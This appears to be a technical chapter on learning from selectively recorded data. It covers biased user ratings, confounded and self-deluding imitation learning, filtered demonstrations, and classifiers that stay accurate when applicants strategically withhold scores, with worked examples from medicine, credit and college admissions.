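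The outside knowledge was two rough guesses, that 7 per cent of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users respond 2.5 times as often, each with a generous margin. The resulting 95 per cent interval was wide, from 38 to 72 per cent, but intervals calculated this way contained the true quality in all 50 repetitions with new response rates. A model's fit to the ratings was a poor guide to its accuracy. A model that treated satisfied and dissatisfied users as equally likely to respond missed the true quality by 26 points but predicted the ratings almost as well as the model that used the two guesses.

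Morandi and Viswanathan also varied the largest ratio between the two response rates from 1 to 30. The error of the estimate that used outside knowledge stayed between 4 and 13 points, while that of the plain average grew from 2.5 to 43. At a ratio of 1, where both groups responded equally often, the outside knowledge was wrong and raised the error from 2.5 to 12.5 points.

The other settings favoured the method, because 7 per cent is exactly the average of the response rates that the simulation used for satisfied users. A real operator sees how many positive ratings arrive per answer but not what share of satisfied users responded. To estimate that share, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of all answers satisfy users. In the example with 8 positive and 20 negative ratings, this gives a response rate of 1.6 per cent for satisfied users and a κ of 2.5. Using either number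 in the calculation just returns the assumed quality of 50 per cent, when the true quality is 80 per cent. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the margins are wide enough to absorb such errors, but the operator still cannot tell where in a wide margin around 50 per cent the true quality lies. The method is more useful for tracking changes in quality, provided that users' response habits stay the same.

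An operator who needs to know the level of quality can have people grade a random sample of answers, a check that Morandi and Viswanathan recommend. If the true quality is 80 per cent, 200 graded answers would estimate it with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, regardless of response rates. Like the lender's random loans, these labels cost money, and paid graders may not be satisfied by the same answers as the people who asked the questions.

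## Imitation learning from experts who choose what they do and show

In imitation learning, an algorithm learns how to act from records of an expert at work, such as a doctor's prescriptions or a driver's steering. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, fits a model that predicts the expert's action from the recorded situation, and then takes the predicted action. As with selective labels, the record includes results only for the actions the expert took. It may also leave out things the expert saw and acted on.

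Suppose that a doctor treats a disease with drug A or drug B. Half the patients have a severe form, which the doctor recognises but does not record. The drugs have these cure rates:

| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Drug B | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |

The doctor gives A to severe cases and B to mild ones, and cures 77.5 per cent of patients overall. In the record, A cures 60 per cent of its patients and B cures 95 per cent, although A would cure more patients if everyone had to take the same drug. Severity is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome and so creates a misleading association between them.

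A learner may want to do any of three things with this record:

- **Copy the doctor's actions.** Without severity, the best prediction is a 50 per cent chance of each drug. A learner who prescribes at those frequencies cures about 69 per cent.
- **Recover how good each drug is.** A learner who takes the recorded cure rates at face value gives everyone B and cures 62.5 per cent. One who knew the true averages would give everyone A and cure 75 per cent.
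- **Do as well as the doctor.** This means curing 77.5 per cent, which no rule that ignores severity can achieve.

A learner can achieve one aim and miss another. The copy reproduces the doctor's frequencies exactly but cures nine percentage points fewer patients, because the drugs go to the wrong people. Shao (2025) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that a learner can also match the expert without knowing how good each action is. If the file included a blood test that reveals severity, a learner could copy the doctor's choice for each test result and cure 77.5 per cent of patients. It would still not know how well A works on mild patients, because none of them receives it.

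### If the expert always picks the best action

A learner trying to recover how good each drug is can assume that the doctor always picks the best option, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do for villagers choosing a trade. This assumption is informative even without a statistical model. If the doctor gives each patient the drug more likely to cure them, B would have cured at most 60 per cent of the patients who received A, and A would have cured at most 95 per cent of those who received B. Giving everyone the same drug would therefore cure at most 77.5 per cent. The learner can conclude that this would do no better than the doctor's choices, but not which drug is better on average, because A's average could be anywhere from 30 to 77.5 per cent and B's anywhere from 47.5 to 77.5 per cent.

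The earlier known-index algorithm gives exact answers, but it needs a known selection rule, linear models, independent normal noise and a reasonable chance of seeing every action. The doctor's record violates the independence assumption, because severity lowers the chance of a cure with either drug. The algorithm also assumes the expert compares the actual results, whereas the doctor knows only each patient's chances of a cure. A learner who made that assumption would conclude that the patients the chosen drug failed to cure were incurable. If the two drugs work independently within each severity group, the other drug would have cured 37 per cent of them.

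Often the record contains actions but no rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the rewards from the expert's choices. Choices depend only on comparisons, so adding the same amount to the reward of every available action changes nothing that the learner can see. If the doctor never errs, the choices reveal which drug is better for a patient but not by how much. If the doctor sometimes errs, and errs less when more is at stake, the frequencies carry more information. In a common model, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so

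log( P(A) / P(B) ) = reward of A − reward of B

If a doctor gave A to 88 per cent of severe patients, the formula would give a difference of 2 between the drugs for those patients, in units that depend on how error-prone the doctor is. The formula needs the frequencies for each kind of patient. If severity is missing from the record, A and B appear equally often, and the formula wrongly implies that the two drugs are equally good. When actions have delayed effects, the learner may not be able to recover even these differences, because either an immediate reward or a later one could explain the same choice.

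### Which recorded variables to use

The blood test makes copying work, but other variables can make it worse. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, use a test called the sequential π-backdoor criterion, which Kumor and colleagues introduced in 2021. The learner starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For each action, the learner picks a set of recorded variables and checks it as follows:

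1. Let all later actions follow the imitator's rule.
2. Delete the arrows leading out of the action, so that any remaining association between the action and the final outcome is not an effect of the action.
3. Check whether the action is unrelated to the outcome once the chosen variables are held fixed.

If every action that affects the outcome has such a set, a learner who copies the expert's choices given those variables will do as well as the expert. In the doctor's case, severity affects both the drug and the cure. If we delete the arrow from drug to cure, the two are still associated through severity, and no recorded variable removes that association. If the blood test is also recorded, holding its result fixed removes the association.

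Tagor and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots that walk through mazes. In one task, the expert controls an ant-like robot and knows which way it is facing. The imitator has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot, so during training the compass reading is associated with the expert's turns without causing them. The criterion leaves the compass out. A similar task uses a humanoid robot, earth tremors and a vibration sensor. After training, the researchers changed the wind or tremors and measured how often each learner reached the goal:

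| Task | Expert | Cloning, all variables | Cloning, selected variables | SQIL, all variables | SQIL, selected variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

SQIL lets the learner practise, with a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded moves and 0 for its own. Practice helps on long tasks, where a cloned policy drifts into situations the expert never met and then cannot recover. In the largest maze, the two cloning results have standard errors of 2.2 and 2.7 points, so the data do not show a difference between them.

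The large gaps elsewhere appear only when the wind changes. When conditions stayed the same, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that did not, and sometimes better, so a developer who tested only under the training conditions would have missed the problem. The method also requires the causal diagram, which the researchers knew because they had built the simulation. Even in the simulation, the selected variables do not fully satisfy the criterion, because the ant's hidden orientation still influences the expert's turns. Tagor and colleagues assume that the remaining variables are informative enough to approximate the expert.

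### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from all the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. When it learns from an expert's records, it can infer what the expert saw from the expert's past actions. These inferences become wrong when the model starts choosing the actions.

Suppose that uncured patients return for a second course, that each course works independently with the same cure rates, and that the doctor never changes a patient's drug. In the record, only mild patients receive B, and they get B again if it fails. A model trained on this record has no basis for its first choice, so it picks a drug at random. If it picks B and B fails, it picks B again, as the doctor did for mild patients. But when B is chosen at random, 93 per cent of the patients it fails to cure are severe. A second course of B would cure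 34 per cent of these patients, while A would cure 62 per cent.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and trace it to one term in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden state, a the action and o the result. Then

- when the expert acts: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- when the model acts: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action chosen without knowledge of θ, so the action carries no information about θ, although its result does. In the example, the doctor never gives B to severe patients, so P(a | θ) is zero for them and the first formula gives severity zero probability whatever the result. The second formula gives severe patients a weight of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and mild ones a weight of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which yields the correct 93 per cent probability of severity.

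An expert's mistakes weaken the delusion but don't remove it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each other arm 10 per cent. In one run of 20 rounds, a model that used the first formula pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and never tried the best one. In all three runs they show for the second formula, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

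The first model gets stuck because each time it pulls an arm, it multiplies the odds that this arm is best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm is poor, the result reduces those odds by a factor of only about 1.7 on average. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback in a similar game. They found sharp thresholds at which a small change in either one turned a learner that matched the expert into one that repeated its first guess for 2,000 rounds. That guess was right one time in five. A learner that used the second formula had no such thresholds and matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The first kind of learner was more reliable when the expert made more errors, because it then treated each of its own actions as weaker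 evidence.

Engineers had already seen this repetition in self-driving cars that kept steering or braking because they had just done so. Swamy and colleagues reproduced it with a simulated running robot. The expert had access to the target speed, but the imitator could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slow. A behavioural-cloning model performed worse when given the last five steps of history, even though that history should have helped it work out the target.

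The same problem arises when language models continue their own text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if it were correct, because people who write such a sentence usually know the author. Ortega and colleagues suggest that self-delusion contributes to language models' false statements, but neither paper measures how much. The effect should be small when the conversation already contains the facts that a human writer would have known.

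### Learning what the expert saw

One remedy is to question the expert while the model acts. Ortega and colleagues call their version counterfactual teaching, and it resembles an older method called DAgger. For the doctor's patients, it would work like this:

1. The model treats a patient, choosing drugs according to its own predictions.
2. At each visit, the doctor examines the patient and says which drug they would give.
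3. The developers train the model to predict the doctor's answer from a history that contains the model's own prescriptions.

When the model tries B at random and B fails, the doctor names A for 93 per cent of the patients. The model therefore learns the right response to its own failures, even though nobody records severity. When Swamy and colleagues tried DAgger on simulated running robots, adding history did not cause the sharp decline they saw with cloning. The drawback is that an expert has to watch the model make mistakes, on real patients or in a good simulation.

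Old records cannot replace the expert's answers. If the model picks A for a recorded patient who received B, nobody knows how that patient would have responded to A. The learner cannot use the record of someone who did receive A instead, because that patient's case was severe. Ortega and colleagues stress that the difficulty remains even when the records contain every possible sequence of actions and results, so it is not due to a shortage of data.

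Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, avoid questioning the expert by letting the learner explore. Their example is a driver who has heard the weather forecast and slows down for ice that is invisible on the road. A cloned driver who is going fast could take its own speed as evidence that there is no ice. Their method has four steps:

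1. The learner acts in the real environment and fits a model that infers the hidden condition from how the environment responds, such as how the car grips the road.
2. It applies that model to the expert's records to estimate the condition in each one.
3. It learns what the expert does under each condition.
4. In use, it updates its estimate from the environment's responses alone, and acts as the expert would under the estimated condition.

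Vuorio and colleagues report that this approach beat behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning on several simulated control tasks. The approach requires the hidden condition to stay fixed during each episode and to affect how the environment responds. They also prove that records alone can be enough, but only if every record is infinitely long and the expert tries every action in every situation repeatedly. The doctor in the example never gives A to a mild patient, so the doctor's records would not qualify. Exploration would mean prescribing drugs partly at random, which raises the same objections as releasing defendants at random.

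A learner can also retrain on the results of its own actions, without an expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a game in which a player flips 15 switches to open a padlock. Ten positions of the code stay the same in every game, and five change. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so a model trained on their games expects the lock to open as soon as it has flipped the last switches, even though it has to guess the five that change. Retraining the model on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, lowered a measure of this false expectation from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games in which the model found the code barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The expert games still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05 per cent of games.

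### Disturbances that the expert does not see

The doctor sees severity, but other confounders can be hidden from both the expert and the imitator. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds with an example from airline pricing. The airline's experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data, and an imitator should try to infer them. Fluctuating operating costs also affect prices, but the experts do not know those costs when they set their profit margins. The imitator should filter out the effect of these costs because it is not part of the experts' policy.

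Earlier observations can serve as instruments for this. Suppose that a hospital doctor sets each day's dose of a fever drug according to the patient's temperature, raising it by 1 unit per degree. A faulty pump adds errors that nobody notices, and each error affects the doses on two consecutive days. Let s be the temperature and d the delivered dose, both measured from their usual levels, and let the fresh pump errors e have a variance of 1 and other influences w on temperature a variance of 0.75:

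- d_t = s_t + e_t + e_(t−1)
- s_(t+1) = s_t − 0.5 d_t + w_t

A pump error that causes an overdose today lowers tomorrow's temperature and also raises tomorrow's dose. Low temperatures therefore tend to occur with doses that are too high for them. Regressing dose on temperature gives a slope of 0.75, so a learner that uses this slope will underreact to fever.

Yesterday's temperature is a valid instrument. The doctor measured it before either error in today's dose occurred. It is related to today's temperature and affects today's dose only through today's temperature. Dividing its covariance with today's dose by its covariance with today's temperature gives 1.25/1.25, the correct slope of 1.

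If each pump error lasts three days, yesterday's temperature is no longer valid, because one of the errors in today's dose also affected it. Ordinary regression now gives 0.56, and using yesterday's temperature gives 0.76. Using the temperature from two days ago gives the correct answer, but the estimate needs more data because that temperature is less closely related to today's.

Shao and colleagues combine this idea with a policy that uses the whole history to infer what the expert saw. If the disturbance lasts fewer than k steps, the history up to k steps ago, h_(t−k), is unrelated to today's disturbance. The correct policy π therefore satisfies

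E[ a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k) ] = 0

where a_t is the recorded action. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the most recent k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated histories, because the recorded ones are related to the disturbance.

The experiments compared DML-IL with other methods on a simulated version of the airline problem and on three simulated robots. The robots had to follow a changing target speed, known only to the expert, while an unseen disturbance affected their movements. Each learner had 40 expert runs of 500 steps. DML-IL came closest to the expert in all four tasks. Behavioural cloning, with or without history, did little better than random actions in the airline task and learned nothing useful on the robots. A method that corrected only for the disturbance, and ignored what the expert saw, did better than behavioural cloning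 but worse than DML-IL. DML-IL lost its advantage over that method in the airline task when the disturbance lasted 20 steps, since history from so long ago gives little information about the current season.

The method works only if the disturbance adds to the expert's intended action and the learner knows how long the disturbance lasts, or at least an upper limit. Shao and colleagues warn that confounding in health care is often not additive, so the method would rarely suit a real hospital as well as it suits the example with the faulty pump. Their target policy also treats the past actions in the history as the expert's, so the instrument does not protect a learner from self-delusion once its own actions fill that history.

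Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, try to find out from the data how long a disturbance lasts. For each earlier state, they fit the policy that would be right if that state were a valid instrument, and compute the part of the expert's actions that the policy doesn't explain. They then test whether this remainder is independent of the state, as it should be if the instrument is valid. The test fails when everything is linear and normally distributed, as in the pump example if its errors are normal. The fitting step makes the remainder uncorrelated with the candidate state, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so valid and invalid instruments both pass.

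Zeng and colleagues ran three simulated control tasks with disturbances lasting three to seven steps. Their test eventually picked a valid instrument more than 80 per cent of the time under every distribution they tried, and their policies beat cloning and two earlier instrument-based methods. But the policies also did so in versions of the tasks with no confounder, so correcting for confounding can't explain all of the improvement.

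### Demonstrations kept because they succeeded

People who build training sets often discard failed attempts. If π(a | x) is the chance that the demonstrator takes action a in situation x, the chance of finding that action among the successes is

π(a | x) · P(success | a, x) / P(success | x)

Filtering therefore weights each action by its recorded success rate. This improves the policy if the recorded rates reflect the actions' effects, but the doctor's rates do not. Of every 200 patients, the doctor gives A to 100, curing 60, and B to the other 100, curing 95. A learner that copies only the successful cases prescribes A 39 per cent of the time and cures 67.3 per cent of patients, slightly fewer than the 68.75 per cent it would cure by copying every case.

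The result is different if the learner filters its own attempts. Suppose it prescribes A and B at random with equal probability. Its choices are unrelated to severity, so A succeeds 75 per cent of the time and B 62.5 per cent. Training on the successes raises A's share to 55 per cent and the cure rate to 69.3 per cent. Further rounds would bring the cure rate close to 75 per cent, the best possible without knowing severity.

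Filtering can also mislead when success depends on several actions in a row. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners began with a heart, because most players who begin with a diamond later pick a heart and lose. A model trained on the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although a diamond is the better start if two more follow. Its overall success rate still rises, from 37.5 to 67 per cent, because it has learned to follow a first diamond with two more. If the model then plays the game and trains on its own wins, diamonds become as common as hearts on the first turn, and each further round of training makes them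 more common. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in fully observed games of this kind, repeated filtering leads to the best policy, provided that the first policy sometimes tries every action.

Developers of language models use the same filter when they sample several answers to a problem, keep those that pass a check and train on them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for its R1 model by keeping only correct responses. Checking the final answer does not remove bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems by sound reasoning and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 right. Filtering cuts the share of guesses from 60 per cent to 27 per cent. This improves the training set, but the remaining guesses now look as reliable as the sound solutions.

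Discarding the failures hides the difference, because both drugs appear to cure everyone in the filtered medical record. A learner who sees only the cures cannot tell whether 60 cures with A came from 60 prescriptions or from 1,000. Keeping a count of the failures for each action would be enough to restore the success rates, although in the doctor's case severity would still confound them.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

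Experts may also behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus doing* (2016), Ho and colleagues had people move through a simple grid in which some colours of tile were safe and others carried a penalty. People trying to teach chose different routes from people only trying to do well, and the teachers' routes revealed more about which colours were safe. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task, learned more from the teachers.

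An algorithm could learn even faster by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to teach, but this is risky if the demonstrator is not. Suppose a student wants to know which patients a doctor treats with treatment A. The doctor might treat only severely ill patients, patients who are severely ill or elderly, or everyone. Three kinds of patient are equally common: severely ill, mildly ill and elderly, and mildly ill and young. The student considers the three rules equally likely, then sees one mildly ill, elderly patient receive A.

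The case rules out "severe only". If the doctor was treating whoever came in, the student should give "severe and elderly" a probability of 60 per cent and "everyone" 40 per cent, because elderly patients make up half of those who get A under the first of these rules and a third under the other. If the doctor picked the case to teach, the rule must be "severe and elderly". A doctor who gives A to everyone would have shown a young, mild patient, because only that case would rule out the other two rules.

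A student who mistakes an ordinary doctor for a teacher becomes certain of a rule that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The opposite mistake leaves the student with the right answer but less confidence in it than the case deserves. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan argued that this asymmetry holds more generally, and that a learner who is unsure whether a demonstrator is teaching should read the demonstrations literally. They found that the literal reading did better on human demonstrations even when people had been trying to teach, because real teachers do not choose their examples exactly as the model of a teacher predicts.

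## Agents who withhold data or report only their best result

An agent *withholds* data when everything it reports is true but it chooses to leave some data out. An applicant who sends only the better of two test scores is withholding data, and so is a company that tests ten versions of a product and publishes only the best result. Applicants and companies often do this because they want others to reach a favourable conclusion, whereas a doctor who picks cases to teach wants the student to reach the right one.

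### When silence gives everything away

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, independently showed that withholding can be useless. Suppose that applicants' test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that a college credits each silent applicant with the average score of all silent applicants. If nobody reported, that estimate would be 50, so everyone above 50 would gain by reporting. Once they report, the silent applicants average 25, and everyone between 25 and 50 gains by reporting too. The estimate then falls to 12.5, and so on until only applicants with a score of 0 have no reason to report. Economists call this *unravelling*. It depends on five premises:

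1. Nobody can report a false score.
2. The college knows that every applicant has a score.
3. Reporting costs nothing.
4. Every applicant wants the college's estimate to be as high as possible, and the college knows this.
5. The college interprets silence correctly, and applicants expect it to.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and may be vague about them but may not lie. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. A buyer who interprets reports correctly is right on average over all products, so without underestimates there can be no overestimates either, and the buyer always reaches the same estimate as under full disclosure.

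### Why people still withhold

The table shows what happens to the 0-to-100 example when one premise fails.

| Situation | Who stays silent | College's estimate for silent applicants | Their true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | Scores of 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting costs the equivalent of 5 points | Scores below 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A fifth of applicants never took the test | Those without a score, and scores below 31 | 31 | 31 |
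| The college assumes silent applicants are average | Scores below 50 | 50 | 25 |

The third row matters most for machine learning, because real data nearly always have some values missing for innocent reasons. If applicants without a score would have averaged 50, then of every 100 applicants, 20 have no score, about 25 hide a low one, and 55 report theirs. The college cannot tell the first two groups apart, so it estimates 31 for everyone in both. This estimate is correct on average, but it is 19 points too low for people who never took the test and about 15 points too high for those hiding a score. The scores on file average 65, instead of the 50 they would average if no one hid a score.

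Milgrom recognised that the proof assumes the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and suggested studying a salesman who has an uncertain number of facts. Hyun Song Shin did so in 1994. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Duke University, explains that managers in Shin's model disclose all the good news and suppress the bad, so investors are sceptical even when the news they hear is good. Suppose a firm has ten projects, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and the manager has a 60 per cent chance of knowing each result. The manager announces three successes. Each of the other seven projects is either a failure or one whose result the manager does not know, so its chance of success is 0.2/0.7, or 29 per cent, and investors should expect 5 successes in total. A naive investor, who expects half of those seven to succeed, would expect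 6.5.

The last row of the table describes a naive reader. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player could disclose or withhold a number. Players disclosed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones, and the other players were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Practitioners make the same mistake when they use *mean imputation*, a common method in machine learning that replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded ones.

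### Two tests and a choice of what to send

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a college that accepts either of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take only one test, for instance because their school required it. Others take both and may hide one score. When an applicant submits one score, the college can't tell whether there was another. The college publishes its admission rule, and applicants submit whichever scores get them accepted.

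In the paper's example, each score is either high or low. The numbers below are an illustration with the same structure, for 1,000 applicants:

| SAT | ACT | Applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 200 | 180 |
| High | Low | 100 | 60 |
| Low | High | 200 | 60 |
| Low | Low | 200 | 20 |
| High | Not taken | 100 | 70 |
| Not taken | High | 100 | 60 |
| Low | Not taken | 50 | 10 |
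| Not taken | Low | 50 | 10 |

If everyone reported honestly, the college would accept each group in which most applicants are qualified: the three groups with a high SAT score and the group whose only score is a high ACT. This rule would wrongly accept or reject 230 applicants. But the 200 applicants with a low SAT and a high ACT can hide their SAT scores and get in. Only 60 of them are qualified, so the number of mistakes rises to 310.

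The college cannot accept applicants who have only a high ACT score without also accepting those who hide a low SAT score. Its best choice is to reject both groups, accepting everyone with a high SAT score and ignoring the ACT, which gives 250 mistakes. This rule rejects the 100 applicants who took only the ACT and did well, 60 of whom are qualified. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data. They say this is partly unavoidable, because if one applicant could get in without reporting anything, everyone could.

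Agents can get away with withholding data only because some data are missing for legitimate reasons. If a college asked for scores on two tests and every applicant had taken both, it could reject incomplete applications, and nobody would hide a score.

### Why truthful classifiers are enough

A *truthful classifier* is one under which no agent gains by withholding or altering the data it reports. For withholding, this means that

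f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever someone with the data x could report x′

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The college's best rule in the example is truthful. The rule with 310 mistakes is not, since a person with a low SAT and a high ACT does better by hiding the SAT score.

A learner can consider only truthful classifiers without losing any accuracy. For any classifier f, a new classifier can give each person the best decision they could have obtained under f by choosing what to withhold. It makes the same decisions as f did when people withheld data to their advantage, so it makes the same mistakes. It is also truthful, because people can't get a better decision by withholding data from it. Economists call this argument the *revelation principle*. In the example, it turns the rule with 310 mistakes into one that accepts people who report both a low SAT and a high ACT. The new rule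 also makes 310 mistakes, but the college can now compare it with other truthful rules and find the best.

The argument requires withholding to be transitive, meaning that if someone can turn x into x′, and x′ into x″, they can also turn x directly into x″. Dropping scores is transitive if people may drop as many as they like. If applicants could drop only one of three scores, a person with two scores might get in by hiding one, while a person with three could not. A new classifier that accepted the complete two-score file would also let in the person with three scores, by dropping one, so it would make different decisions from the old classifier.

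### Three ways to train one

Krishnaswamy and colleagues offer three methods. The *min-cut* method finds the best truthful classifier when the learner knows how common each kind of applicant is and what share is qualified. It treats the task as a network problem:

1. Draw a point for each kind of applicant, plus a source and a sink.
2. Draw a link from the source to each point, with a cost equal to the number of unqualified applicants of that kind. Cutting this link means accepting them.
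3. Draw a link from each point to the sink, with a cost equal to the number of qualified applicants. Cutting this link means rejecting them.
4. Wherever applicants of one kind can pass for another by withholding, draw a link from the first point to the second with infinite cost. No affordable cut can then reject the people who withhold while accepting the file they would send.
5. Find the cheapest set of links whose removal separates the source from the sink.

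Standard algorithms solve the last step quickly. In the college example, the minimum cut adds up to 20 + 40 + 30 for the three groups it accepts and 60 + 20 + 60 + 10 + 10 for the five it rejects, which gives the 250 mistakes found earlier. The method's weakness is that it treats every combination of values separately. With many features, hardly any new applicant matches one in the training data, and the cut doesn't determine whether to accept the rest.

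The *maximum ensemble* combines several simpler classifiers. Each one uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks any of them. The ensemble accepts an applicant if at least one of its members does. If an applicant hides a score, the members that use it reject them and the other members' decisions stay the same, so hiding never helps. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier has this form. Their training algorithm refits each member in turn on the applicants whom all the others reject, because the ensemble accepts the remaining applicants regardless of that member's decision. It repeats this until the number of mistakes stops falling. With k features there are 2^k possible feature sets, so in practice the ensemble uses only a few features or only small sets.

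The third method modifies logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results, and accepts anyone whose total exceeds a threshold. The learner rescales every feature so that it is never negative, counts a missing feature as 0, and sets any negative coefficient to 0 after each training step. Leaving out a feature can then never raise the total. The intercept must be allowed to be negative, because otherwise the model would accept everyone. The paper's pseudocode constrains the intercept as well, presumably by mistake.

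A feature that counts against an applicant, such as debt, would get a coefficient of 0 under this restriction. The learner can instead include a reversed copy, such as 100 minus the debt, or split the feature into bins and give each bin its own coefficient. Someone who hides their debt then gets no points for it, just like someone in the worst bin.

### Experiments on credit data

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on four public sets of credit data, with 690 cases from Australia, 1,000 from Germany, 5,910 from Poland and 30,000 from Taiwan. They balanced each set so that guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20 per cent of the feature values at random to represent data missing for non-strategic reasons. The simulated applicants then withheld values whenever doing so helped them. The table shows accuracy averaged over 100 runs when the learner could use all the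 features and had split the numerical ones into bins.

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation, honest applicants | 80.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Mean imputation, applicants who withhold | 72.3% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| Sign-constrained regression | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| Maximum ensemble on four selected features | 79.4% | 63.2% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
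| Min-cut | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |

The truthful methods need only one row each because they give applicants no reason to withhold data. Sign-constrained regression is at most 3 percentage points less accurate than imputation on honest data, but when applicants withhold data, imputation is about as accurate as guessing in Poland and Taiwan. Min-cut fails because there are too many combinations of features. When restricted to four binned features, it was 62.9 to 78.9 per cent accurate, close to the other two methods. Without bins, sign-constrained regression was only 49.9 per cent accurate on the four features from Taiwan, and the ensemble was more dependable.

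Another common way to handle missing data is to train a separate model for each pattern of missing features. On four features from the Australian data, this method's accuracy fell from 80.8 per cent with honest applicants to 54.5 per cent with strategic ones, because applicants could choose among many models and often found one that approved them. Imputation occasionally did well by luck. On the same four features, it reached 79.1 per cent with strategic applicants, nearly matching the ensemble's 79.2, because the averages it filled in happened to count against them.

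These experiments measure how much a perfectly informed applicant could gain from withholding. The applicants and the gaps were both simulated, so the experiments don't show how often real borrowers withhold information or how well they choose what to withhold.

### The need for honest training data

All three methods assume that the training data contain every score past applicants had, and that applicants withhold scores only later, when the finished classifier decides about them. In practice, colleges and lenders mostly have files in which earlier applicants had already chosen what to report.

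Suppose the college in the example starts with the rule that accepts a lone high ACT score. It retrains every year on the files it received, and eventually learns which applicants were qualified, including those it rejected. In the first year, 200 applicants hide a low SAT score, so 300 files show only a high ACT. Only 120 of these applicants (40 per cent) are qualified, so the retrained rule rejects such files. Hiding the SAT score no longer helps, so the next year's applicants send both scores. The files with only a high ACT now come from the 100 people who took just that test, and 60 per cent of them are qualified. The college accepts such files again, and the withholding resumes. The college keeps alternating between 310 and 250 mistakes a year, and retraining never reveals the cause.

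Correcting the old files for last year's rule, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues do, would not by itself stop next year's applicants from exploiting the new rule. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how to find the best truthful classifier when the training data are strategic responses to an earlier, known classifier.

The college can also collect the missing scores after the decision, when its students have less reason to hide them. However, it can collect them only from people who enrolled, so the labels are selective.

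### Evidence from test-optional colleges

Many American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit a test score. In *Uneducated Guesses* (2011), the statistician Howard Wainer examined students who had taken the SAT but entered Bowdoin College without submitting their scores. Their scores averaged about 120 points lower (out of 1600) than those of students who had submitted them, and their first-year grades were about 0.2 points lower. As the theory predicts, students who withheld their scores tended to have lower ones. But their average was still far above the lowest possible score, which is consistent with some applicants having other reasons for not sending a score.

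Applicants also misjudge which scores would help. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds*, studied one highly selective college. Among high-achieving applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds, 10.2 per cent of those who reported their scores got in, compared with 2.9 per cent of those who withheld them. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. But the college judged scores relative to an applicant's background, so a score below its overall average could still be impressive, and many applicants apparently did not know this.

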